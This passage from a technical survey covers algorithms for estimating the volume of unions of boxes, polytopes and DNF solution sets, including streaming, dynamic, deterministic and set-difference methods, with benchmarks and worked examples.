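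For an error of at most 10% with probability 3/4, the limit is 6,309 points. The formula for this limit also includes the number of sets, but that term matters only for streams of more than about 10⁴⁵⁵ sets. With 10,000 sets, the one-pass method makes at most 63 million membership tests. Karp–Luby–Madras makes 18 million for the same guarantee, so the one-pass method's advantage is memory rather than speed.

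For boxes, the time per update grows only linearly with the dimension d. The update time of an earlier streaming method by Srikanta Tirthapura and David Woodruff grows like (log Δ)^d, where Δ is the number of grid positions on each axis. For ten 32-bit coordinates, (log Δ)^d is about 10¹⁵. In 2012 they claimed a bound linear in d, but they later retracted it.

The method also has uses outside geometry. Software testers often want to know how many combinations of values for, say, three settings a growing collection of tests has tried. Each test covers a set of combinations, one for every choice of three settings, and the number tried is the size of the union of these sets. The method can update its estimate of that size after each test without storing the tests.

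*Improved Streaming Algorithm for the Klee's Measure Problem and Generalizations* (Nandi, Vinodchandran and colleagues, 2024) removes the number of sets from the memory bound. Its algorithm keeps many small samples at every rate and ignores new points when a sample is full, because the resulting error is small on average. But the new bound replaces the logarithm of the number of sets with a second factor of log₂ of the number of grid points. With ten 32-bit coordinates, that factor is 320, so, ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only for streams of more than 2³²⁰ sets.

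### Why deletions are harder

The one-pass method can't undo an insertion. When a set B arrives after a set A, the method deletes the stored points that lie in both. If someone later removes B, those points should count again as part of A, but the method has kept neither the points nor A.

In *Dynamic and Streaming Algorithms for Union Volume Estimation*, Bhore, Bringmann and colleagues (2026) handle deletions by storing all the current sets. Removing sets is easy if nobody adds new ones. Their data structure keeps a random sample of points from the union and counts how many sets contain each one. Deleting a set lowers the counts of the points inside it, and a point leaves the sample when its count reaches zero. If too few points are left for an accurate estimate, the data structure draws a new, denser sample.

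The logarithmic method, which Jon Bentley and James Saxe published in 1980, is a standard way to add insertions to a structure that supports only deletions. It divides the collection of sets into bins with capacities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. To insert a set, the method finds the smallest bin with room for it and everything in the smaller bins, moves them all there, and rebuilds that bin. Large bins therefore rarely need rebuilding. To answer a question about the whole collection, the method combines the answers from the bins.

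This works for finding the nearest of many points, for instance, since the nearest point overall is the nearest of the bins' answers. It fails for union volume because the bins' unions can overlap. If two bins each have a union of volume 8, the union of both could have any volume from 8 to 16.

Bhore and colleagues avoid this problem by combining samples instead of volumes. Each sampled point has a second counter, which records how many sets in smaller bins contain it, and the estimate includes only points where this counter is zero. The estimate therefore counts each part of the union once, in the smallest bin with a set that covers it.

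Suppose we insert A, B and C in that order. A starts in the bin for one set. When we insert B, both move to the bin for two sets, and C then goes into the empty one-set bin. At 100 points per unit of area, C's bin has about 800 sampled points and the other has about 1,400. About 500 of the 1,400 lie in C, so only 900 are added to C's 800, and the estimate is again 17. If we now delete C, its bin becomes empty and the second counters of the 500 points return to zero. All 1,400 points then count, so the estimate is 14, the area of A ∪ B.

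The method needs on the order of log⁵(n/ε)/ε² steps per insertion or deletion, averaged over a long sequence of changes, and log⁴(n)/ε² steps to compute an estimate. One reason for the high powers of the logarithm is that the errors of the bins can add up, so the estimate for each bin has to be about 1 + log₂ n times as accurate as the final answer. For 10,000 sets, this requires about 200 times as many sampled points per bin.

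The result holds for any sets that support the three queries, in any dimension. No comparable method existed before, even for triangles in the plane. The exact data structure for changing collections described earlier works only for boxes and takes about n^((d−1)/2) steps per change. For small collections, rerunning Karp–Luby–Madras after each change takes fewer steps than the new method. With ε = 10%, and ignoring constants, the new method is faster only above about 15 million sets.

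### Recent sets and convex bodies

If sets leave the collection in the order they arrived, we don't need to store them. Bhore and colleagues extend the one-pass method by having it record when it drew each stored point. For the three rectangles at 100 points per unit of area, the final sample has about 500 points from A, 400 from B and 800 from C. To estimate the area of the last two rectangles alone, we ignore the points from A and divide the remaining count, about 1,200, by 100, which gives the correct area of about 12.

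The same sample can therefore be used to answer questions about the last ten sets or the last thousand. The method keeps samples at several rates, because a sample suited to a large union may contain almost no points from a small one. Each sample goes back as far in time as its size limit allows. An update takes on the order of log²(n/ε)/ε² steps.

For convex bodies in a fixed dimension d, one method supports arbitrary deletions without storing the bodies. It first uses a random hash function to choose a subset of the points of a fine grid. Inserting a body adds one copy of each chosen point inside it, and deleting the body removes exactly the same copies. To find these points without checking the whole grid, the method encloses the body in a rotated box and searches the box by integer linear programming, which is fast when the dimension is fixed. The time and memory grow only with powers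 of log(nR/(εr)), divided by ε², where each body contains a ball of radius r and lies in a cube of side R. The constants grow very quickly with the dimension because the box can have up to (12d⁴)^d times the volume of the body, which is almost a billion times in three dimensions.

### How fast the DNF counters run

Researchers have measured the speed of union estimation most thoroughly on DNF formulas, where each term defines a set of solutions and the volume of the union is the number of solutions to the formula. *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter* (Soos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) presents Pepin, a counter based on the one-pass method. A direct implementation of that method could handle only a few hundred variables, because deciding how many points to draw can mean simulating 2¹⁰⁰ or more coin tosses. Pepin draws this number from a Poisson distribution instead of a binomial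 one, because Poisson samples are easier to generate.

Drawing the assignments then took over 99% of the running time, although later terms deleted almost all of them. Pepin therefore chooses values only when it needs them to check a later term, as the lazy version of Karp–Luby–Madras does.

The test set had 900 random formulas with 100 to 100,000 variables, 300 to 800,000 terms, and 3 to 43 variables per term. Each counter had 500 seconds per formula and was allowed an error of up to 80%, with up to a 36% chance of exceeding it. DKLRCounter uses a different stopping rule from Karp–Luby–Madras, and DNFApproxMC uses random hashing.

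| Counter | Formulas finished | Average time in seconds, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pepin | 900 | 2.16 |
| Karp–Luby–Madras | 690 | 130 |
| DKLRCounter | 641 | 168 |
| DNFApproxMC | 270 | 375 |

Soos and colleagues state that they count each unfinished formula as 1,000 seconds, but the averages are possible only if it counts as 500. The 1,000-second penalty would make Pepin's lead even larger. Pepin's average error was about 10% on the formulas that an exact counter could solve.

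In January 2026 Burkhardt and colleagues ranked the methods very differently. They included Pepin in the speed test described earlier, which allowed an error of only 5%. Pepin took 288 seconds for 1,000 variables and terms and about 93 minutes for 10,000, and it didn't finish within a day for 100,000. Karp–Luby–Madras was 72 times as fast as Pepin on the smallest size and 23 times as fast on the next. The fastest method in the test was Burkhardt and colleagues' own fixed-order method, which took 26 minutes for 10 million variables and about six and a half hours for 100 million.

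The tolerance explains much of the reversal. With the loose settings of the first test, Pepin never stores more than about 100 assignments. With the strict settings, it can store almost 30,000. At two bits per variable, these take up to 74 megabytes for a formula with 10,000 variables. Pepin goes through the stored assignments for every term, while the other counters work on one assignment at a time. Burkhardt and colleagues also found that Pepin spent much of its time waiting for the operating system. Earlier comparisons often reported only processor time, which leaves out this waiting.

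They also designed new formulas. In the older test sets, the terms are independent and have a fixed length, so almost every assignment becomes a solution as the number of terms grows, and drawing random assignments would be enough. In the new formulas, the terms fall into groups that share a "stem" of common variables, and a term can be true only if its group's stem is true.

This makes the formulas only slightly less trivial. The published settings for the scaling test use two stems, each with one variable for most input sizes and two for the largest. About 75% of assignments are solutions with one-variable stems and 44% with two-variable stems, so direct sampling would need only about 500 to 2,000 random assignments to reach the required accuracy. The results compare the counters' speed on large inputs fairly, but they don't cover formulas whose solutions are rare, which are the ones Karp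 and Luby invented their method for.

In a separate test on formulas with 4 to 32 variables, every counter except Pepin met its guarantee. Pepin sometimes missed it on the smaller formulas, and Burkhardt and colleagues suspect an error in its proof. The Poisson numbers may be the cause. If a formula has only 16 solutions, the binomial version keeps p at 1 and stores all of them, so its answer is exact. A Poisson number with mean 16 is typically off by 4, or 25%. The proof by Soos and colleagues doesn't cover formulas with so few solutions.

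## Approximation without randomness

Without random samples, we can get a crude estimate of a union's volume in polynomial time. The union's volume is between V, the volume of its largest set, and S₁, the sum of the n volumes. Since S₁ is at most nV, the geometric mean √(V·S₁) is within a factor of √n of the true volume. For the three rectangles, it is √(8 × 24), or 13.9, while the true area is 17. For 10,000 boxes, the guarantee is only a factor of 100. Using the volumes of all intersections of up to k boxes as well, as in truncated inclusion–exclusion, improves the factor only to the order of √n/k.

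Bringmann and Friedrich ask whether a deterministic algorithm can approximate the volume of a union of boxes within any constant factor in polynomial time when the dimension grows with the input. The question still seems to be open as of the end of November 2026. Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, describe deterministic approximation schemes for problems of this difficulty as relatively rare.

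A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the volume of a union of boxes to within a constant factor would also let us approximate it to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. If U is a union of n boxes in d dimensions, then U × U is a union of n² boxes in 2d dimensions, and its volume is the square of U's. Suppose the algorithm is always correct to within a factor of 2. We can apply it to the product of eight copies of U, which is a union of n⁸ boxes, and take the eighth root of the answer. Since the eighth root of 2 is about 1.09, the result is within about 9% of the volume of U. More copies reduce the relative error ε further, but the exponent of n in the running time grows like 1/ε.

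### Boxes and DNF formulas

Since boxes can encode DNF formulas, as in the #P-hardness proof, a deterministic algorithm for boxes would also count DNF solutions with the same relative error. In the Weizmann Institute's *Approximating the Number of Satisfying Assignments in DNFs*, Oded Goldreich describes finding a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for this task as a challenge from the early 1990s and apparently the first significant step towards removing randomness from all polynomial-time algorithms. By the argument with copies, even a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the volume of a union of boxes within a constant factor would be enough.

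An algorithm for DNF formulas wouldn't immediately work for boxes, because the number of terms in the natural translation can grow exponentially with d. This translation writes each coordinate in binary and uses one variable per digit. For example, on an axis from 0 to 8, three digits label the eight unit intervals. The interval [1, 7] then contains every pattern except 000 and 111, and describing it takes three terms: the first digit is 1 and the second 0, the second is 1 and the third 0, or the third is 1 and the first 0. Fewer terms are not enough, because any term that allows two of the patterns 001, 010 and 100 also allows 000. A box with this interval on each of ten axes needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms.

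Boxes with a common corner at the origin avoid this problem if the variables can have different probabilities of being true. Suppose the boxes end at 1, 2 or 4 on an axis of length 4, and let y and z be independent variables, each true with probability 1/2. The condition "x is at most 2" has the same probability as z, and "x is at most 1" has the same probability as "y and z". In both versions the second condition implies the first, so the two pairs have the same joint distribution. With longer lists of ends, each additional variable is true with probability equal to the ratio of two neighbouring ends. Every box becomes a single term, so a deterministic algorithm for DNF formulas with weighted variables would also solve the hypervolume problem. This doesn't work for intervals that also have a lower end, because "x is greater than 1" becomes "y is false or z is false", which is not a single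 term.

Bringmann and Friedrich doubt that a deterministic approximation scheme for unions exists, because Bárány and Füredi proved that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the volume of a d-dimensional convex body within a factor of about (d/log d)^d using only membership queries. That theorem depends on the parts of the body that the queries miss, whereas a list of box coordinates describes the union completely. Most complexity theorists expect every randomised polynomial-time algorithm to have a deterministic counterpart, which would include the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm for boxes.

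### Relative error in quasi-polynomial time

If we allow slightly more than polynomial time, a deterministic algorithm for boxes can achieve any relative error. It works by turning additive error into relative error. With the boxes ordered as for the first-set rule, let f_i be the fraction of box i that lies outside all earlier boxes (1, 3/4 and 3/8 for the rectangles A, B and C). The volume of the union is then the sum of each box's volume times its f_i.

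If the additive error in each fraction is at most ε/n, the error in the total is at most (ε/n)·S₁. Since S₁ is at most n times the union's volume, the relative error is at most ε. *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm* (Gopalan, Meka and Reingold, 2012) traces this reduction for DNF formulas back to Karp, Luby and Madras.

To estimate each fraction, we stretch box i into a unit cube, so that its intersections with the earlier boxes are also boxes, and round the ends of their sides to b binary digits. For 10,000 boxes in ten dimensions and ε = 1%, 38 digits per coordinate keep the rounding error below half of the allowed error of ε/n. Each point is then a string of 380 bits. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can compare each coordinate with the ends of each box and determine whether any box contains the point. Deterministic algorithms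 can estimate the fraction of inputs that such a constant-depth circuit accepts. They take quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the input size.

These algorithms use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short string of bits, the seed, into a long one. A generator fools a class of circuits with error δ if, for every circuit in the class, the fraction of seeds whose output the circuit accepts is within δ of the fraction of all inputs that it accepts. The algorithms try every seed instead of sampling at random, which takes 2^r trials for a seed of r bits. In *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials*, Chattopadhyay, Hatami and colleagues (2026) construct generators with similarly short seeds for circuits that can also test whether a number of bits is odd or even. These generators make it possible to estimate, in quasi-polynomial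 time and with additive error, the volume of the set of points that lie in an odd number of boxes.

### Almost polynomial time for DNF formulas

For DNF formulas, the running time comes much closer to polynomial if an additive error is acceptable. The best generator that works for every formula with n variables and m terms, due to De, Etesami, Trevisan and Tulsiani, has a seed length of about log²(mn/ε). With 1,000 variables, 1,000 terms, ε = 1% and all hidden constants set to 1, that is about 700 bits, or 2⁷⁰⁰ seeds. An ideal seed would have about 27 bits, which gives only about 100 million seeds.

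Luby and Veličković found a faster method in 1991 by making the generator depend on the formula. Gopalan and colleagues simplified it and reduced its running time:

1. Delete every term with more than w = log₂(m/ε) variables. A random assignment satisfies each of these with probability less than ε/m, so the answer changes by at most ε.
2. Distribute the variables among buckets with a hash function, and delete any term with more than 6·log₂(w/ε) variables in one bucket.
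3. Fill each bucket from its own seed, with a generator designed for short terms. Go through every combination of seeds and find the fraction of the resulting assignments that satisfy the formula.
4. Repeat this for every hash function in a small family, and return the largest fraction.

Choosing the largest fraction is correct because deleting terms can only lower the count, and the second step lowers it by at most ε on average over the hash functions. The method is faster because each term has only about log log n variables in any bucket, so the seeds for all the buckets total about log n·log log n bits instead of log² n.

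The generator for short terms works because overlap makes many terms redundant. Take ten terms of the form "x and y_i", with a different y_i in each. If x is true, at least one of the terms is true with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰. Replacing all ten with the single term "x" therefore adds only one assignment in 2,048, and deleting one of the ten loses only one in 2,048. Terms like these, which share a core but no other variables, form what combinatorics calls a sunflower. Any long enough list of short terms contains a similar collection, so the same steps can be repeated until the list is short. Gopalan and colleagues prove that for terms with at most w variables, (w log(1/ε))^(O(w)) terms are enough to bound the formula from above and below with error ε, however many terms the formula has.

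The table compares the methods for formulas where the number of terms is polynomial in n. The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors.

| Method | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One generator for all formulas | additive, down to 1/n^c for any constant c | n^(Õ(log n)) |
| Luby and Veličković | additive, fixed | n^(exp(O(√(log log n)))) |
| Gopalan and colleagues | additive, down to 1/(log n)^c | n^(Õ(log log n)) |
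| Gopalan and colleagues, at additive error ε/m | relative, fixed | n^(Õ(log n)) |

For relative error (last row), the reduction needs an additive error of ε/m, and at that accuracy the method is no longer better than a single generator for all formulas. It is still better if at least one term has at most about log log n variables. Satisfying assignments then make up at least 1/(log n)^c of all assignments for some constant c, so an additive error of ε/(log n)^c gives a relative error of at most ε.

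An additive estimate of the number of solutions also gives an additive estimate of the number of non-solutions, but the same isn't true of relative estimates. This also holds for the covered and uncovered volumes of boxes. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) points out that, for this reason, exact counting is equally hard for DNF formulas and their negations, but approximate counting is not.

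None of this is practical, because with ε = 1% the algorithm's second step deletes nothing unless w is at least 78, which means more than 10²¹ terms. By comparison, the randomised fixed-order counter of Burkhardt and colleagues handles a million terms in a few minutes.

### Obstacles to a shorter seed

Gopalan and colleagues conjectured that even fewer terms are enough to approximate a formula with short terms. *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (2019) proves that, for a fixed error, the number of terms needed is at most exponential in w. Using this bound would shorten the seed for each bucket by a factor of at most about log w. However, the theorem gives a formula that agrees with the original on most inputs, while the generator's proof requires bounds from above and below. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) still uses the 2012 generator for formulas with short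 clauses.

Shortening the seed of a generator for all DNF formulas would also solve a hard problem about circuits. Servedio and Tan (2018), in *Deterministic search for CNF satisfying assignments in almost polynomial time*, observe that reducing the exponent of the logarithm from 2 to 1.99 would give an explicit function of n bits that needs about 2^(n^0.5025) gates in a circuit with three layers. For decades the best lower bounds were of the form 2^(c√n) for a constant c. OpenAI proved a larger bound in 2026, and Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, raised it to 2^(c√(n log n)). For very large n this is still smaller than the bound that the shorter seed would imply. This obstacle doesn't apply to algorithms that examine the formula, like that of Gopalan and colleagues.

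Even finding a single assignment that a DNF formula leaves uncovered is difficult without randomness. If such assignments make up a fraction ε of the total, about 1/ε random guesses will find one. A deterministic search can fix one variable at a time, always keeping the half with the larger estimated uncovered fraction. But the errors add up over the n steps, so each estimate must have an additive error of at most about ε/(4n), and the counting algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time at that accuracy. Servedio and Tan reduce the number of steps by fixing many variables at once, which gives a running time of n^(Õ((log log n)²)) when ε is at least 1/(log n)^c.

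### Point sets that work for every rectangle

Researchers have also looked for a small fixed set of points that can replace random points for every box at once. Even, Goldreich, Luby, Nisan and Veličković started in 1992 with combinatorial rectangles, which are products of arbitrary sets of coordinate values, one set per axis. They wanted the fraction of the points in any rectangle to be within δ of the fraction of the domain that the rectangle fills. In 1996, Armoni, Saks, Wigderson and Zhou constructed a set of polynomial size whose error tends to zero as the dimension grows. By 2012, barely more than polynomially many points were known to be enough even for errors as small as 1/n.

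We can find the volume of a single rectangle by multiplication, so these sets are meant for combinations of rectangles. If no two boxes restrict the same axis, the points outside all the boxes form a product of sets, one for each box's group of axes. This product is a combinatorial rectangle, so we can use a suitable point set to estimate its volume, and hence the union's, with additive error δ.

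The guarantee weakens when boxes restrict the same axes. Every intersection of boxes is a box, so the point set has error at most δ on each term of the inclusion–exclusion formula, but for n boxes the formula has 2^n − 1 terms, and their errors can add up. With δ = 1%, the estimate for the three rectangles could be wrong by 7% of the surrounding domain, and for twenty boxes the bound is useless. The error is additive even when the boxes restrict different axes, so a box that fills less than δ of the domain may contain none of the points.

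Researchers studied rectangles as a step towards both counting DNF solutions and removing randomness from algorithms with very little memory. OpenAI reached the second goal in October 2026 by proving L = RL = BPL, which means that randomness doesn't let algorithms with logarithmic memory solve any more yes/no problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes 38 results from OpenAI's release, including this one, and none is about counting DNF solutions. L = RL = BPL doesn't provide a DNF counter either, because an algorithm that tests a random assignment against many terms has to reread the same random bits, and logarithmic memory is too small to store them.

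### Polynomials that lie above the union

In 2019 Jean Lasserre and Youssouf Emin developed a method for polytopes and for sets with curved boundaries described by polynomial inequalities. The method encloses the union in a large box and finds a polynomial p that is at least 1 on every given set and at least 0 on the rest of the box. The integral of p over the box is then an upper bound on the volume of the union, and it is easy to compute term by term. Overlap causes no difficulty, because the condition on p at a point is the same whether the point lies in one set or ten.

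For example, the intervals [−1/2, 1/4] and [−1/4, 1/2] have a union of length 1 inside [−1, 1]. The best constant polynomial is 1, which gives a bound of 2. The best polynomial of degree 2 is (4/3)(1 − x²), which has an integral of 16/9, or about 1.78. Degree 4 lowers the bound to 76/45, or about 1.69. The bounds approach 1 slowly as the degree grows, because smooth polynomials are approximating a function that drops abruptly from 1 to 0.

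A computer finds the polynomial by semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. These matrices represent sums of squares. The program ensures that expressions such as p − 1 aren't negative on a set by building them from sums of squares multiplied by the polynomials from the inequalities that define the set. Each set needs its own main matrix, which has C(d + k, k) rows for a polynomial of degree 2k in d dimensions, or 1,001 rows for degree 8 in ten dimensions.

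For a fixed degree, the size of the program is polynomial in n and d, but there is no useful guarantee on the error. Applying the method to the region outside the union gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds limits the additive error once both are computed. If failure is rare, the upper bound may still be many times the true volume. The lower bound can also take much more computation. A point outside all n polytopes violates at least one inequality from each, so if each polytope has s inequalities, describing the outside region can require up to s^n sets, though many may be empty.

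### Collections with fast deterministic schemes

For some #P-hard counting problems, deterministic algorithms achieve relative error ε in polynomial time. One is the knapsack problem of counting the selections from n items that have a total weight of at most T. These selections correspond to the corners of a cube that lie in a half-space, so their number is a discrete version of the volume of the single polytope that Dyer and Frieze proved hard to measure exactly.

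The algorithms add the items one at a time and keep a table showing, for each possible weight, how many selections weigh no more than that. There may be a huge number of possible weights, but with n items, no count exceeds 2^n, so rounding the counts to powers of 1 + ε leaves only about n/ε different values. For 100 items and ε = 1%, that is about 7,000. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (2026) gives the running time of the first such schemes as about n^3/ε, and Jin and colleagues reduced it to about n^2.4/ε^1.4.

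The same approach fails for a union of boxes because the boxes overlap. After fixing some of a point's coordinates, a knapsack algorithm needs to store only the total weight so far, but an algorithm for boxes has to track which boxes can still contain the point. There can be up to 2^n such sets of boxes.

A recent result for graphs does apply to some unions of boxes in growing dimension. Each vertex of a graph gets an axis of length 1 + λ, and each edge gets a box that restricts the axes of its two endpoints to [0, λ] and leaves the others free. At an uncovered point, the vertices whose coordinates are at most λ form an independent set, because no edge joins two of them. An independent set of s vertices contributes λ^s to the uncovered volume. For λ = 1, the uncovered volume is the number of independent sets, like the 5 in the earlier example with three variables.

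The total of these volumes is the partition function of the hardcore model in statistical physics. *Deterministic Approximate Counting Beyond Bounded Degree* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that approximates it to relative error ε in time polynomial in the number of vertices and 1/ε, if λ stays a fixed percentage below a threshold that depends on Δ, the largest number of edges at any vertex. The threshold is 1.05 for Δ = 5, so each box can cover half of each of its two axes. For Δ = 100 it is 0.028, which allows about 2.7% of each axis.

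The algorithm moves from each vertex to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on, which produces too many paths to list. It therefore replaces a long weighted sum over these paths with the average of M terms, choosing each term to bring the running average as close as possible to the true sum. The error is at most proportional to 1/√M, the same rate as for random sampling, but the algorithm chooses the terms deterministically.

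The algorithm estimates the uncovered volume, which is in general harder to approximate than the volume of the union, and an accurate enough estimate also gives the volume of the union. A single box fills (λ/(1 + λ))² of the domain. If λ is close to the threshold, this fraction is at least of order 1/d², where d is the number of axes, so estimating the uncovered volume with relative error of order ε/d² gives the volume of the union with relative error ε, still in polynomial time. The method doesn't extend to arbitrary boxes, which may restrict many axes at once and overlap much more heavily.

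## Cutting overlapping polytopes into disjoint pieces

The deterministic algorithm for boxes in the last section estimates how much of each box lies outside all the earlier boxes. We can also find these leftover parts exactly, by cutting them into polytopes that share at most boundary points. The volume of the union is then the sum of the volumes of the pieces. There can be far more pieces than original sets.

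### Removing one polytope from another

The part of a polytope P outside another polytope Q can be split into one piece for each of Q's inequalities, taken in order. Each piece contains the points of P that violate its inequality and satisfy all the earlier ones. Every point of P outside Q violates at least one inequality and belongs only to the piece for the first one it violates, so the pieces don't overlap and together they fill the part of P outside Q. Each piece is a polytope because violating a linear inequality means satisfying the opposite one.

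Take the rectangles B = [2, 6]×[1, 3] and A = [0, 4]×[0, 2]. To remove A from B, we go through A's four inequalities:

- x₁ ≥ 0: no point of B breaks this, so the piece is empty.
- x₁ ≤ 4: the points of B that break this form [4, 6]×[1, 3], with area 4.
- x₂ ≥ 0: the piece is empty.
- x₂ ≤ 2: the points that break this but obey x₁ ≤ 4 form [2, 4]×[2, 3], with area 2.

The part of B outside A has area 4 + 2 = 6.

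To remove several polytopes, we remove them one at a time, each from all the pieces left so far. Removing A from C = [3, 5]×[0, 4] leaves [4, 5]×[0, 4] and [3, 4]×[2, 4]. Removing B from these two leaves three unit squares, [4, 5]×[0, 1], [4, 5]×[3, 4] and [3, 4]×[3, 4]. The union of the three original rectangles is therefore made up of six disjoint rectangles, and its area is 8 + 6 + 3 = 17.

In higher dimensions we can't see which pieces are empty, so we use linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. We use it to find the largest ball that fits inside the piece. For each inequality a·x ≤ b, the centre x and radius r must satisfy a·x + |a|r ≤ b, where |a| is the length of the vector a. If the largest possible r is positive, the piece has volume. If it is zero, the piece is flat, and if it is negative, the piece is empty. For the part of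 B where x₁ ≤ 0, for example, the conditions include x₁ − r ≥ 2 and x₁ + r ≤ 0, so r is at most −1 and the piece is empty.

Activation regions are already disjoint, but the method is still useful for them if a property can fail in several ways. Suppose a network's output has to satisfy three linear inequalities. Within one activation region, the inputs that satisfy all three form a polytope. Removing it from the region leaves at most three disjoint pieces, while inclusion–exclusion needs up to seven terms.

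For some families of sets the saving is much larger. Earlier we saw the n halves of the unit cube defined by x_i ≤ 1/2. The inclusion–exclusion formula for their union can't be shortened below 2^n − 1 terms, but set difference splits the union into only n pieces. The i-th piece contains the points where x_i is the first coordinate that is at most 1/2, so the volumes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

### How many pieces there can be

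A box in d dimensions is defined by 2d inequalities, so removing one box from another leaves at most 2d pieces, or four in the plane and 20 in ten dimensions. If the removed box lies strictly inside the other, any division into convex pieces needs at least 2d of them. Two points just outside the centres of different sides of the removed box can't be in the same piece, because the segment between them passes through the hole.

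If we remove n polytopes with m inequalities each, every removal can split each piece into m, which gives a bound of m^n pieces. The number of pieces can grow this fast when the dimension grows too. For example, in the cube [0, 3]^d, let the i-th slab be the part where 1 ≤ x_i ≤ 2. The first slab stays whole, removing it from the second leaves two pieces, removing both from the third leaves four, and so on, for a total of 2^d − 1. With 20 slabs, this is 1,048,575 pieces, the same as the number of terms in inclusion–exclusion. The volume of the union is easy to find directly. It is 3^d − 2^d, because the slabs miss only the 2^d unit cubes in the corners.

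In a fixed dimension, a different bound prevents exponential growth in n. Baotić (2009), in *Polytopic Computations in Constrained Optimal Control*, derives it by extending the boundary of every inequality to a full hyperplane. The hyperplanes cut space into cells. Each piece is made up of whole cells, and no two pieces share one, so there are at most as many pieces as cells. By a formula that R. C. Buck published in 1943, M hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most

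C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, d)

cells, which is of order M^d/d! when M is large. Here M is nm. For ten triangles in the plane, m^n is 59,049, while Buck's formula gives 466. *Complexity of Integer Programming in Reverse Convex Sets via Boundary Hyperplane Cover* (2024) uses the same argument to remove polyhedra from any convex set, even one with a curved boundary, in order to search what is left for points with integer coordinates.

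When there are few polytopes in a high dimension, m^n can be the smaller bound. For five polytopes with 20 inequalities each in ten dimensions, m^n gives at most 3.2 million pieces, while Buck's formula gives at most about 2 × 10¹³.

The hyperplane bound has the right order of growth but isn't exact, although Baotić states that it can't be improved. Removing one triangle leaves at most three pieces, while the formula allows seven. Removing fifty vertical and fifty horizontal strips from a square can leave 51² = 2,601 separate rectangles, which no method can describe with fewer convex pieces. Similar grids of slabs in d dimensions leave on the order of n^d regions.

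### Order and early checks

The number of pieces also depends on the order of removal. When we removed A and then B from C, we got three unit squares. If we remove B first, C splits into [3, 5]×[0, 1] and [3, 5]×[3, 4]. Removing A next trims the first piece to [4, 5]×[0, 1] and leaves the second unchanged, so we end up with two pieces.

To get this saving, Baotić's algorithm first checks whether a polytope overlaps the current piece, and skips it if it doesn't. For example, A lies entirely below the piece [3, 5]×[3, 4], but its inequality x₁ ≤ 4 comes before x₂ ≤ 2 in our list, so without the check, the line x₁ = 4 would cut the piece in two unnecessarily. The result would still be correct, but the algorithm could take much longer, because every unnecessary piece goes on to the next removal and may split again.

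Baotić also recommends discarding, before the first cut, every inequality of Q that all points of P satisfy. When A is removed from B, this leaves two of A's four inequalities. Since the bounds depend on the number of inequalities, this can reduce them considerably when there are many polytopes.

For a union, we can also choose which sets to keep whole. Starting with C, then adding A and finally B, gives four rectangles instead of six:

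- C itself, with area 8
- [0, 3]×[0, 2] from A, with area 6
- [2, 3]×[2, 3] and [5, 6]×[1, 3] from B, with areas 1 and 2

Dielissen and Kaldewaij proved that dividing a region into the fewest boxes is NP-hard in three dimensions, although the problem can be solved in polynomial time in the plane.

Requiring polytopes to be disjoint can greatly increase the number needed to describe actual formulas. The solver ttc described one formula with 7 overlapping polytopes instead of 20,595 disjoint ones.

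### Software from control engineering

Much of the software for polyhedral set difference comes from explicit model predictive control. A model predictive controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose its next action, such as how far to open a valve. The explicit version solves this problem in advance for every state of the system. For linear systems with linear constraints and a linear or quadratic cost, the result is a list of polytopes, each with its own affine formula for the best action.

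Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos used set difference in 2002 to find these polytopes. After finding one, they reverse its inequalities one at a time to divide the rest of the state space, then search each part in the same way. Baotić's algorithm extends this to removing many polytopes. It completes all the removals on one piece before returning to the next. The Multi-Parametric Toolbox, a MATLAB package that Baotić helped to write, includes set difference.

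In the worst case, the algorithm solves on the order of (nm)^(d+1)/d! linear programs to remove n polytopes from one. Baotić found this bound very pessimistic in tests of a related task, checking whether a list of polytopes completely covers a given one. The check uses the same procedure but stops as soon as it finds a piece that lies outside every polytope in the list.

The larger test used random hyperplanes to cut a cube into as many as 500 polytopes, in 2 to 12 dimensions, and checked whether the polytopes covered the cube. They always did, so the algorithm could never stop early. Average times stayed below roughly 100 seconds on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 and, in every dimension, grew approximately with the square of the number of polytopes. By contrast, Buck's formula gives a maximum of about 5 × 10³⁵ pieces for 500 polytopes with ten inequalities each in 12 dimensions.

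Baotić compared the algorithm with mixed integer programming, which searches for an uncovered point using a true/false variable for each inequality. For most of the larger problems, mixed integer programming did not finish within 24 hours. In two and three dimensions, with up to 60 overlapping polytopes, it finished but was always slower than the algorithm.

These times don't show how long a full set difference would take on heavily overlapping polytopes. The 500 polytopes were disjoint and no pieces were left at the end, so the program never had to store or measure a long list of them.

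### Boxes with a common corner

If all the sets are boxes, the pieces are boxes too, and measuring each one takes d − 1 multiplications. The most developed methods are for the hypervolume problem, where the boxes share a corner. *A Box Decomposition Algorithm to Compute the Hypervolume Indicator* (Lacour, Klamroth and Fonseca, 2015) cuts the union into one piece for each inner corner of its boundary.

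Take the rectangles [0, 4]×[0, 1], [0, 3]×[0, 3] and [0, 1]×[0, 4]. The upper boundary of their union is a staircase with inner corners at (3, 1) and (1, 3), and we also count its two ends, (4, 0) and (0, 4). The corners correspond to these pieces:

| Corner | Piece | Area |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | [0, 4]×[0, 1] | 4 |
| (3, 1) | [0, 3]×[1, 3] | 6 |
| (1, 3) | [0, 1]×[3, 4] | 1 |
| (0, 4) | none | 0 |

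The areas add up to 11.

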